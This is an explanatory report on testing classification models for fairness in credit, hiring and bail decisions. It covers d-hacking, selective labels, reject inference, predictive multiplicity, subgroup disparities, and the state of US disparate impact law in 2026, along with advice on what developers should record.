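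This problem arises when a critic proposes an alternative model after seeing all of a lender's records. A properly kept test set avoids it, because nobody could build the rule without seeing both datasets. The selection gap can be measured without labels, so one solution for that gap is to freeze both models and compare them on people who apply afterwards.

### D-hacking

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking", or d-hacking, for choosing models that look fair on a particular sample but may not be fair in use. The name comes from p-hacking, where researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A developer can d-hack on purpose or by accident.

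One demonstration used four types of model, trained on Boston mortgage records with software designed to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. The training was repeated with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Type of model | Average selection gap over ten splits | Gap on the split that most flattered logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
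| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

On average, logistic regression had about twice the gap of any other type, but on one split it looked the fairest. A lender that reported only that split could present its least fair option as its fairest, and the accuracy figures would not reveal this, since logistic regression was 92.6% accurate on that split and 92.3% on average. On the German credit data, logistic regression had an average gap of 9.2 points, but a gap of only 0.8 points on the split where it was smallest. This shows how much results from a small dataset can vary between splits, but not that anyone would pick a bad model, because all four types had average gaps between 8.1 and 9.2 points.

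Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that changing the test can have the same effect as changing the model, and lenders have a lot of freedom in choosing how to test. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on interviews with people in the field, reports that regulated lenders routinely test for discrimination but their methods vary widely.

Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers record every analysis they run and register their fairness tests in advance. Averaging results over several data splits also helps, but it measures a type of model, so the specific model the lender will use still needs its own test set. Critics of a lender can d-hack too. Laufer and colleagues point out that if two models looked alike during development, a critic with later data can pick whichever turned out to have the smaller gap and say the lender should have chosen it.

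### When the labels cover only accepted people

Even a large, untouched test set can mislead if it leaves out the people the old model rejected. A bank has to lend to people to learn whether they repay, and an employer has to hire them to learn how well they work. This is called the selective labels problem. It makes a new model hard to check, because a model with a smaller gap in errors between groups often accepts people whom the old one would have rejected.

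Suppose the employer in the hiring example has always hired on the test and is considering the work sample. Over all 100 applicants, each rule makes 10 errors. But the employer has outcomes only for the 46 people it hired, and among them the test made 3 errors and the work sample would have made 5. The work sample looks worse because this comparison leaves out the 12 people who pass only the work sample, 7 of whom would have been good hires.

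The employer would also find no gap in false negative rates. Nobody it hired was a false negative, so the measured rate is zero in both groups, although the test rejects 50% of B's qualified people and 5% of A's. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap in true positive rates, which is the same size as the gap in false negative rates, is zero when measured only on accepted people, whatever the true gap is. They also prove that equal accuracy for the two groups among accepted people does not guarantee equal accuracy among all applicants.

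Much of the outcome data can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications to LendingClub from 2012. The company issued 53,367 of these loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected the rest, so their outcomes are unknown. Without further assumptions, the share of all applicants who would have repaid could be anything from 11% to 98%. The features are not fully comparable either. The amount recorded for a rejected application is the full amount requested, but for an issued loan it may be a lower amount set by the credit department.

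Coston and colleagues measured the effect on their Australian loan data, where simulated outcomes for every applicant let them compare testing on everyone with testing only on funded applicants. Testing only on funded applicants understated the group disparities for every method they tried. It also overstated how well the models trained only on funded loans ranked applicants by risk.

Courts have the same problem with bail. Jailed defendants have no chance to reoffend, so *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes past bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy measured only on released defendants may be overstated where it matters most, for example if the jailed defendants would not have reoffended.

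### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lenders often fill the hole with estimates, a practice known as reject inference. In one version, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid, and treats the predictions as labels. Coston and colleagues used this approach, and state the two assumptions behind it:

- Accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features would repay at the same rate. This fails if loan officers turned people down for reasons that are not in the records.
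- Every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. This fails if the lender had a strict cut-off, because it then has no outcomes for anyone below it.

Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in the estimates distort a gap. For the accuracy gap:

measured gap = true gap − (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of each group that the model rejects, and ε is the amount by which the estimates overstate how many of those people would repay. If the estimates are too low, ε is negative. The formula shows that estimates that are equally wrong about both groups can still distort the gap, because the groups have different rejection rates.

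The bank with 1,000 applicants and a cut-off of 0.7 rejects 25% of A and 60% of B. Suppose its estimates of repayment among rejected applicants are 10 points too low in each group. Rejections then look more justified than they are, so measured accuracy is 2.5 points too high in A and 6 points too high in B. The measured accuracy gap is 8 points when the true gap is 11.5, and the measured gap in false negative rates is 28 points when the true gap is 31.

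Estimates of how rejected applicants would have repaid can also seem to confirm the decisions to reject them. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia, built from data on approved applicants. When its developers applied it to 264 rejected applicants, it rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk. This agreement cannot show that either the model or the earlier decisions were right, because none of the 264 had a loan to repay.

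The most reliable way to collect some of the missing labels is to approve a small random share of the applicants the bank would otherwise refuse. In the credit example, approving 5% of the 320 refused applicants would mean 16 extra loans, of which about 9 would default. Sixteen loans provide too little information, so the bank would have to continue for some time. A cheaper option is to check whether refused applicants repaid other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. If the bank can do neither, it can recalculate the gap under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about how many refused applicants would have repaid. The bank can measure the selection gap without these labels because it knows whom it accepted.

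### Whose decisions depend on the choice of model

A new model can pass these checks and still change the outcome for many individuals. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of this, both relative to a reference model and a tolerance:

- Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different decision from at least one good model.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the developer switched to any single good model.

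In one illustration, 100 people are split equally among the four combinations of two yes-or-no features, and those with exactly one "yes" are qualified. Four straight-line boundaries tie for the best accuracy, and each misclassifies a different 25 people. Any two of them classify 50 people differently, so the discrepancy is 50%. For every person, at least one boundary gives a different classification from the others, so the ambiguity is 100%.

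Two models can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong, which limits the discrepancy:

discrepancy ≤ (2 × reference model's error rate) + ε

Inaccurate models therefore leave more room for disagreement. Marx and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets about defendants and prisoners, where even the best models were wrong about a third of the time. For each person, they used an integer program to look for the most accurate model that reversed that person's prediction. If its error was within the tolerance, they counted the person as ambiguous.

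With a tolerance of one percentage point, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For rearrest predictions on the COMPAS data, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. Fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings gave only 10% and 7%, so a developer who just retrains a model will probably underestimate both. In predictions of violent crime, the ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people. If the model were chosen at random, chance would therefore affect the predictions for a much larger share of African-American defendants.

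Ambiguity counts a person even if 999 models agree and one does not. Cooper and colleagues use a measure called self-consistency, the chance that two models trained on different samples agree about someone. If B₁ of B models accept a person and B₀ reject them:

self-consistency = 1 − (2 × B₀ × B₁) ÷ (B × (B − 1))

Agreement between models can be scored for each person as the chance that two models, picked at random, make the same prediction. The score is 1 when the models are unanimous and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With 101 random forests trained on the COMPAS data, about half the people in the test set scored below 0.7, so for each of them at least about 18% of the models differed from the majority prediction. Nearly a quarter of the test set scored about 0.5. The average gaps between groups were small, so a check on groups alone would have missed this disagreement.

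The Catalan recidivism study found much more agreement. Among 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similarly small gaps, two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. The models gave quite different weights to the features, but they mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people close to the boundary. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* suggests agreement may be higher because its models also had to have small gaps and never penalise progress in rehabilitation, which left fewer models to choose from. But the search was not exhaustive. Judging by the difference between Marx and colleagues' two methods, a full search could find many more people whose prediction depends on the model.

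### When narrowing a gap makes decisions less stable

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, found that narrowing the gap in error rates between groups can make individual predictions less consistent. They trained random forests to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, and the forests mostly agreed about each student. They then applied a method to each forest that narrowed the gap but slightly reduced accuracy. Afterwards, about half the students still got consistent predictions, but for 20% the prediction was close to a coin flip. Checking only the group gaps and accuracy would have missed this change.

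A limit on the gap can increase disagreement between models, even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues explain this with a single cut-off. Suppose the most accurate cut-off has too large a gap. The best permitted cut-offs may then be one somewhat higher and one somewhat lower, with the same accuracy and the same gap. The decision for anyone who scores between these two depends on which one the developer picks.

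Equal accuracy across groups does not prevent a person's result from depending on which model is chosen. For example, ten models could each be wrong about a different tenth of every group. All ten would be 90% accurate for each group, yet every person would get a wrong answer from one of them.

The size of the problem depends on the method. On data from a Brazilian university entrance exam, two methods made predictions less consistent for the less stable half of the students and more consistent for the other half. With a third method, the models agreed on 90% of students. A developer can test for inconsistency by repeating the whole procedure, including the step that narrows the gap, with perhaps ten random seeds and counting how many people's decisions change.

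### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

If one model rejects a person whom an equally accurate model would accept, that person can complain that the rejection had no good reason. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) add in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* that such people cannot predict how an employer will treat them, so they cannot tell which applications deserve the most effort. If they work on the weakness that led to a rejection, the next update of the model may make that work pointless.

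One reply is that nobody is owed a particular model. An employer with 50 jobs and 55 equally promising applicants must reject five, and those five would have no stronger claim to a job under another model. This argument is fairly convincing for a single employer, especially when the disputed cases are close to the boundary. It is weaker if the uncertainty falls mostly on one group, as in the COMPAS data. It is also weaker when many employers use the same system, because they then all reject the same people. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues take this last worry from the philosophers Creel and Hellman, and give the example of HireVue, a recruitment company that serves more than a third of America's 100 largest firms.

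Averaging many models' scores makes the result depend less on any one training run. In Long and colleagues' experiments, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data, or 17 on another set of student records, restored the least consistent predictions to the level of consistency they had before the gap was narrowed, and the gap stayed small. However, they have not proved that the gap will always stay small. Averaging also makes the model harder to explain, and training 30 versions may take too much computing power if the model is large. If 51 of 100 models reject someone, the decision is still close, although the next average will probably reject them too.

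A system can also abstain. Cooper and colleagues' method makes no prediction for people whose self-consistency is too low, and it improved accuracy for the rest. The people without a prediction still need a decision. If a human reviewer makes it, the organisation also has to check how consistent the reviewer is, whether the reviewer's errors differ between groups, and whether one group has to wait for review more often.

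When the records cannot separate borderline applicants, a deliberate lottery gives each of them the same chance. If every employer drew its own lots, the same people would not lose everywhere. But people often dislike random decisions, according to the recidivism study. A lottery also makes sense only for cases that are really tied, since drawing lots among people with different chances of repaying discards information.

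Finally, the organisation can give the person the benefit of the doubt, which Marx and colleagues suggest considering. The recidivism study tested this by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. Compared with the scoring systems the researchers had trained without regard to the gaps, this lowered the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% but raised the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. Overall accuracy improved, partly because most prisoners do not reoffend. The training data also included some recently released prisoners only if they had reoffended, which probably made the models overestimate risk. Raising the cut-off might have had much the same effect.

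Giving the benefit of the doubt is harder to justify when places are scarce than when a mistake would keep someone in prison longer. In the hiring example, it means hiring everyone who passes either assessment, which produces the fewest errors but requires 58 jobs.

### Subgroups

A model can have the same error rate for men and women, and for Black and white people, but a higher one for Black women. Suppose four subgroups have the same number of qualified people, and a model rejects 10% of the qualified white women and Black men but 30% of the qualified white men and Black women. The false negative rate is 20% for each sex and 20% for each race, so separate checks on sex and race would miss the disparity between subgroups.

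*Black Loans Matter* (2020) warns that lenders' compliance checks can miss discrimination against subgroups. It also cites research on American mortgages which found that algorithmic lending made acceptance rates more equal, but that borrowers were still charged racial premiums, which were 0.053 percentage points on home purchase loans. A lender should therefore compare loan terms across groups as well as approvals.

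Combining attributes such as sex, age and nationality quickly increases the number of subgroups and shrinks each one. Women make up under 4% of the releases in the Catalan data, so there would be too few young foreign women to calculate a reliable error rate. If a developer checks 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, about one will look significantly different by chance even if the model treats them all alike. The developer can list the most important subgroups in advance, report how many people each rate is based on, and collect more data on subgroups where the gap looks large but is uncertain.

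### After deployment

A model that passes every test can still develop a large gap later, because the people it is used on may change. The mix of groups may shift, or a feature may stop predicting the outcome. Black, Gillis and Hall tested this by training models to reduce the selection gap in one part of the Boston area and then applying them in another. The gap grew for all four types of model. For logistic regression, it rose from 8.7 points to 30.6 while accuracy rose from 81.9% to 91.8%, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have missed the larger gap.

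The lender can monitor the selection gap as soon as it makes decisions. Error rates take longer, since borrowers may need years to repay or default, and the lender will again see outcomes only for the people it accepted. Monthly figures are noisy. If the lender gets 800 applicants from A and 200 from B each month and accepts 87.5% and 80% of them, the monthly gap has a standard error of about 3 points. A rise of 5 points in one month could be chance, but the same rise over a year almost certainly would not be. The lender should decide beforehand what size and duration of change will trigger an investigation.

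Each retrained model needs the same checks. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues cite evidence that when a developer updates a model, the people whose predictions change tend to be those on whom equally good models disagree. The bank can keep a list of applicants whose decisions were unstable in the original test and check how the new model classifies similar applicants.

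## Defending the choice under discrimination law

An organisation may have to justify its model to a regulator or a court. The legal argument about choosing between equally accurate models has developed mainly in the United States, in hiring and credit. Black and colleagues discuss three federal statutes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment; the Fair Housing Act, which covers renting, buying and mortgages; and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit.

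### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, for example by setting a higher pass mark for women. Disparate impact means using a rule that ignores these characteristics but still rejects one group more often, without a good enough business reason. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate.

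The Supreme Court first accepted claims of this kind in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about employment. A disparate impact case usually has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice has a disparate impact on a group.
2. The business shows that it has a legitimate reason for the practice. Under Title VII, the practice must be related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
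3. If the business succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that a different practice would meet the business's needs with less harm to the group, as the National Women's Law Center (2026) explains in a guide to Title VII.

A plaintiff normally offers an equally accurate model with a smaller selection gap at the third step. Suppose the employer in the hiring example hires based on the test, and a rejected applicant from group B sues. She first points out that the employer hired 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.6, and federal hiring guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The employer replies that the test classifies 90% of applicants correctly. She then proposes the work sample, which is just as accurate and has no selection gap.

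She could still lose. With only 100 applicants, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points, so a court might attribute it to chance. The employer could also argue that the work sample costs more to run, or that it leads to five bad hires instead of three.

The first step usually compares selection rates, not accuracy. In the credit example, the accuracy gap is 11.5 points whether the cut-off is 0.7 or 0.5, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.53 at 0.7 and 0.91 at 0.5, so the legal risk is much higher at 0.7. Narrowing only the accuracy gap may not reduce this risk. A model that selects equal shares of both groups but judges one of them much less accurately would not normally lead to a disparate impact claim.

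### How good an alternative has to be

Courts and regulators disagree about how well an alternative must perform. In June 1989 the Supreme Court held in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* that it must be equally effective. Congress rejected that decision in 1991 by telling courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before the ruling, but that law was also unclear.

Some courts have since asked for an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, suggested that "comparably effective" was enough. The federal housing department rejected the stricter standard, partly because many housing practices are hard to quantify.

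For a classifier, this dispute is about how much less accurate an alternative model can be. An equally effective model has to match the existing one's accuracy, while a comparably effective one might be half a percentage point less accurate. Even the stricter standard needs some tolerance in practice, as Upstart's monitor argued.

The law on costs is also unsettled. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, a federal appeals court held that avoiding extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. Other courts have rejected expensive alternatives, particularly when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, took action against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota for letting car dealers add to customers' interest rates. It suggested three alternative policies to each company, even though all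 three would have reduced interest revenue.

### The argument for a duty to search

Under the usual approach, the person suing has to find the alternative. Black and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for classifiers. A rejected applicant seldom has the lender's data, its training code or the money for a search. The lender has all of these, and it already compares many models to find the most accurate one. Upstart's monitor needed most of two years to find alternatives, even with the company's cooperation.

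They propose that a business should have to show, at the second step, that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory algorithms before it used the model. The second step is about necessity, and a business can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller selection gap. The third step would remain, so an applicant could still propose a model that the business had missed.

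Some precedents support making employers prove that no acceptable alternative existed. The appeals court in *Lorillard* required this proof. In 1975, the Supreme Court described the third step, where the plaintiff shows that an alternative exists, only in passing and without expressly rejecting *Lorillard*. The 1978 federal hiring guidelines made a reasonable search for alternatives part of justifying a test, and in 2006 another appeals court still treated the lack of alternatives as part of the employer's burden.

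Other authorities have instead required the person suing to prove that a better alternative exists. The housing department adopted this rule in 2013 so that neither side would have to prove a negative. A duty to search partly avoids this problem, because the business would have to prove only that it made a reasonable effort to find a better model, not that none exists.

Hays and colleagues' stopping rule is one answer to the worry that the search would never end, and Black and colleagues would require a business to record why it stopped. They answer the objection about cost by arguing that a business should at least make any improvement that pays for itself, as a new feature can. They add that it should follow practices that research has shown to work, and do more when the disparity is larger. But a small lender may find it hard to predict how much searching a court would consider reasonable.

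A harder problem is deciding which models are equivalent. Each extra performance requirement leaves fewer models that qualify, so a business could write its requirements to exclude every alternative. Black and colleagues would make the business justify its requirements. That seems right, but courts would then have to distinguish excuses from real needs, such as an employer's need to avoid very expensive bad hires.

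If a business finds a fairer model and rejects it, an applicant can use the rejection as evidence against the business in court. A cautious business might therefore prefer not to search for one. A legal duty to search would change that incentive, because failing to search would also count against the business. This is a good argument for requiring the search instead of just recommending it.

### When using group membership is discrimination

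A business that reduces disparate impact can expose itself to a claim of disparate treatment, depending on how it uses group membership:

| Use of group membership | Example | Risk of a disparate treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| To compare finished group-blind models | Retraining and keeping the model with the smallest gap | Lowest, but disputed |
| During training only | Limiting the selection gap while fitting the model | Higher |
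| To choose a proxy | Using address because it correlates with race | High |
| In each decision | A separate cut-off for each group | Highest |

Separate cut-offs carry the highest risk because the lender refuses some people it would have accepted if they belonged to another group. Using a proxy doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considers it intentional discrimination for a lender to base decisions on a neutral characteristic that it chose for its correlation with a protected one (*Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability*, 2026). This would probably apply to the bank that accepts borderline applicants from the east of the city, if it chose address to lend to more of group B.

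Black and colleagues dispute the view that the Supreme Court ruled out choosing among group-blind models when it struck down race-conscious college admissions in 2023. That case involved colleges that used race in decisions about individual applicants, and it turned on a constitutional rule that does not apply directly to private businesses. A developer who compares the selection gaps of finished models, by contrast, makes no decision about an individual that depends on that person's race. They accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

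The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit statute against some lenders, takes a view that conflicts with this argument. In a 2026 policy statement, it quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Scalia argued that disparate impact law often makes employers judge policies by their racial outcomes and choose them for that reason, which is itself discriminatory. On this view, a group-blind model can still be challenged if race was the reason for choosing it. In the hiring example, the six people from group A who lose the job when the employer switches to the work sample could complain that the employer changed the rule because of race.

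The facts of *Ricci* suggest that an employer is in a stronger position if it compares the two rules on past applicants and chooses one before the next round than if it switches after seeing who would get the jobs. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing that they favoured white candidates. The Court held this unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the majority said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

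### How lenders test their models

*The Fair Lending Model* describes 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders handle these rules. Every interviewee who worked for a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. Lenders commonly rank their models by risk, review each feature, and then compare outcomes across groups for the riskiest models. Some keep red, yellow and green lists of features. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

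Lenders' searches for alternatives vary widely. Most interviewees described a "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one feature at a time and retrains the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's. Other lenders accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee said that modellers often treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC, the ranking measure, as meaningful, although sampling error would be far larger in any realistic test.

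Some interviewees thought these strict limits were inconsistent, because the same companies may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. The criticism is fair, although a lender could reply that a loss it accepts at the start adds to any later decline. It would need to show that the total matters to its business.

Fear of disparate treatment claims also limits the searches. Many lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them, and let only the testers see group data. One engineer said modellers might learn only that they had to change a model, without seeing the analysis behind the request. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates disparities, but limits how often they can use it, because 150 rounds of feedback could in effect reveal the group data. At one company, lawyers approved a search that used group data only to measure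 finished models.

Lenders also differ in what justification they accept. One compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers the model low risk if it does not widen the existing difference. Laufer and colleagues' work on base rates suggests this comparison is a weak defence. Another often does no statistical testing on models that use ordinary credit data, because it considers such models standard practice.

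Interviewees said that supervision mattered more than the risk of lawsuits. Financial regulators can examine lenders routinely, without first suspecting discrimination. Several lenders searched for alternatives and kept records partly to get through these examinations. Employers face less of this pressure because the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints.

Regulatory supervision also had limits. One engineer said companies tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers other characteristics. Some teams put more effort into justifying disparities than reducing them. Executives could also reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk.

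The sample was not representative and included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Interviewees may have presented their employers' work favourably. The study is therefore good evidence that practices vary, but weaker evidence of how common each one is. The interviews predate most of the recent changes in federal policy.

### Credit law at the end of 2026

Since then, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give it low priority. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The bureau now holds that the statute does not cover disparate impact, a position it had never taken before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes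 Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It received about 64,500 comments on the change, most of them opposed.

The Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion on 12 June. It reasoned that the credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" or "because" of protected characteristics, and that this wording implies intent. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act also contain phrases about the results of an action, such as "otherwise adversely affect", but the credit statute does not. In 2018 the office had informally advised that the opposite reading was reasonable, when the legal test gave agencies more freedom to interpret statutes. Some lower courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the credit statute, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute allows them.

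In August the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims in any context but would continue to pursue intentional discrimination. It also modified the obligations in three earlier settlements, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*.

Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development organisations sued the CFPB over the new Regulation B on 29 October. They want the federal court in Massachusetts to stop the removal of disparate impact and changes to the rules on discouraging people from applying and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

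Lenders can still face disparate impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage lenders remain exposed. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis, because they can also still be liable under many state laws. The FTC's statement does not override these laws.

States may also step up their own enforcement. On 3 September, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported that California's legislature had passed a bill that would let the state do more to enforce discrimination law in lending and housing. The governor could still have vetoed the bill, so lenders should check whether it became law.

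### Employment law at the end of 2026

Title VII explicitly covers disparate impact, so an agency cannot remove that liability by changing a regulation. But on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's guidelines for applying it are unconstitutional, because they allow liability based on effects alone and pressure employers to make decisions by race. In its view, the law should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

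They would also make all three steps harder for an applicant who sues (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The applicant would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity. The employer would have to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Any alternative would have to be equally effective.

Under this approach, almost any classifier that predicts job performance would pass the second step, so the employer would have no duty to search there. At the third step, an applicant could still propose an equally accurate model with a smaller selection gap, but might also have to show that the employer probably intended to discriminate. Black and colleagues require equal accuracy in their definition of a less discriminatory algorithm, to show that alternatives exist even when the law requires equal performance.

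Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. Workers can still sue under existing precedent unless the courts change it. The EEOC has already stopped bringing disparate impact claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the agency's decades-old guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

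An employer that stops testing its model could therefore lose a private disparate impact case, but changing the model because of test results could expose it to a disparate treatment claim. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* (2026) advises employers to keep documenting the business necessity of their hiring practices and to avoid intentional discrimination.

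### What a developer should record

The memos that lenders prepare for regulators are a useful template for these records. According to one interviewee in *The Fair Lending Model*, such a memo describes the model, its features, its performance and the tests. It also lists any less discriminatory algorithms the lender found and explains why the lender did or did not adopt them.

Recording the measures and tolerance in advance also helps to answer a charge of d-hacking. If the employer in the hiring example has 50 jobs to fill, its record might look like this:

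| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and performance measure | Hire people who can do the job; count wrong hires and wrong rejections equally |
| Tolerance and reason | At most one extra error per 100 applicants, because managers consider a smaller difference unimportant |
| Group measures | Selection rates, with false negative rates as a further check |
| Rules considered | Test, work sample, or either |
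| Errors | 10, 10 and 8 |
| Selection rates in A and B | 50% and 30%; 50% and 50%; 57.5% and 60% |
| Use of group membership | Only to compare the rules on past applicants |
| Reason for stopping | No other assessment was ready for the next hiring round |
| Choice and reason | Work sample: as accurate as the test, with no selection gap; hiring on either would need 58 jobs |
| Approval | Name of the person responsible, and a date before the next round |

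If the employer keeps the test because bad hires are expensive, it should record how it estimated that cost. An estimate made before the comparison would be more convincing than one made after the employer learned that the work sample had a smaller gap.
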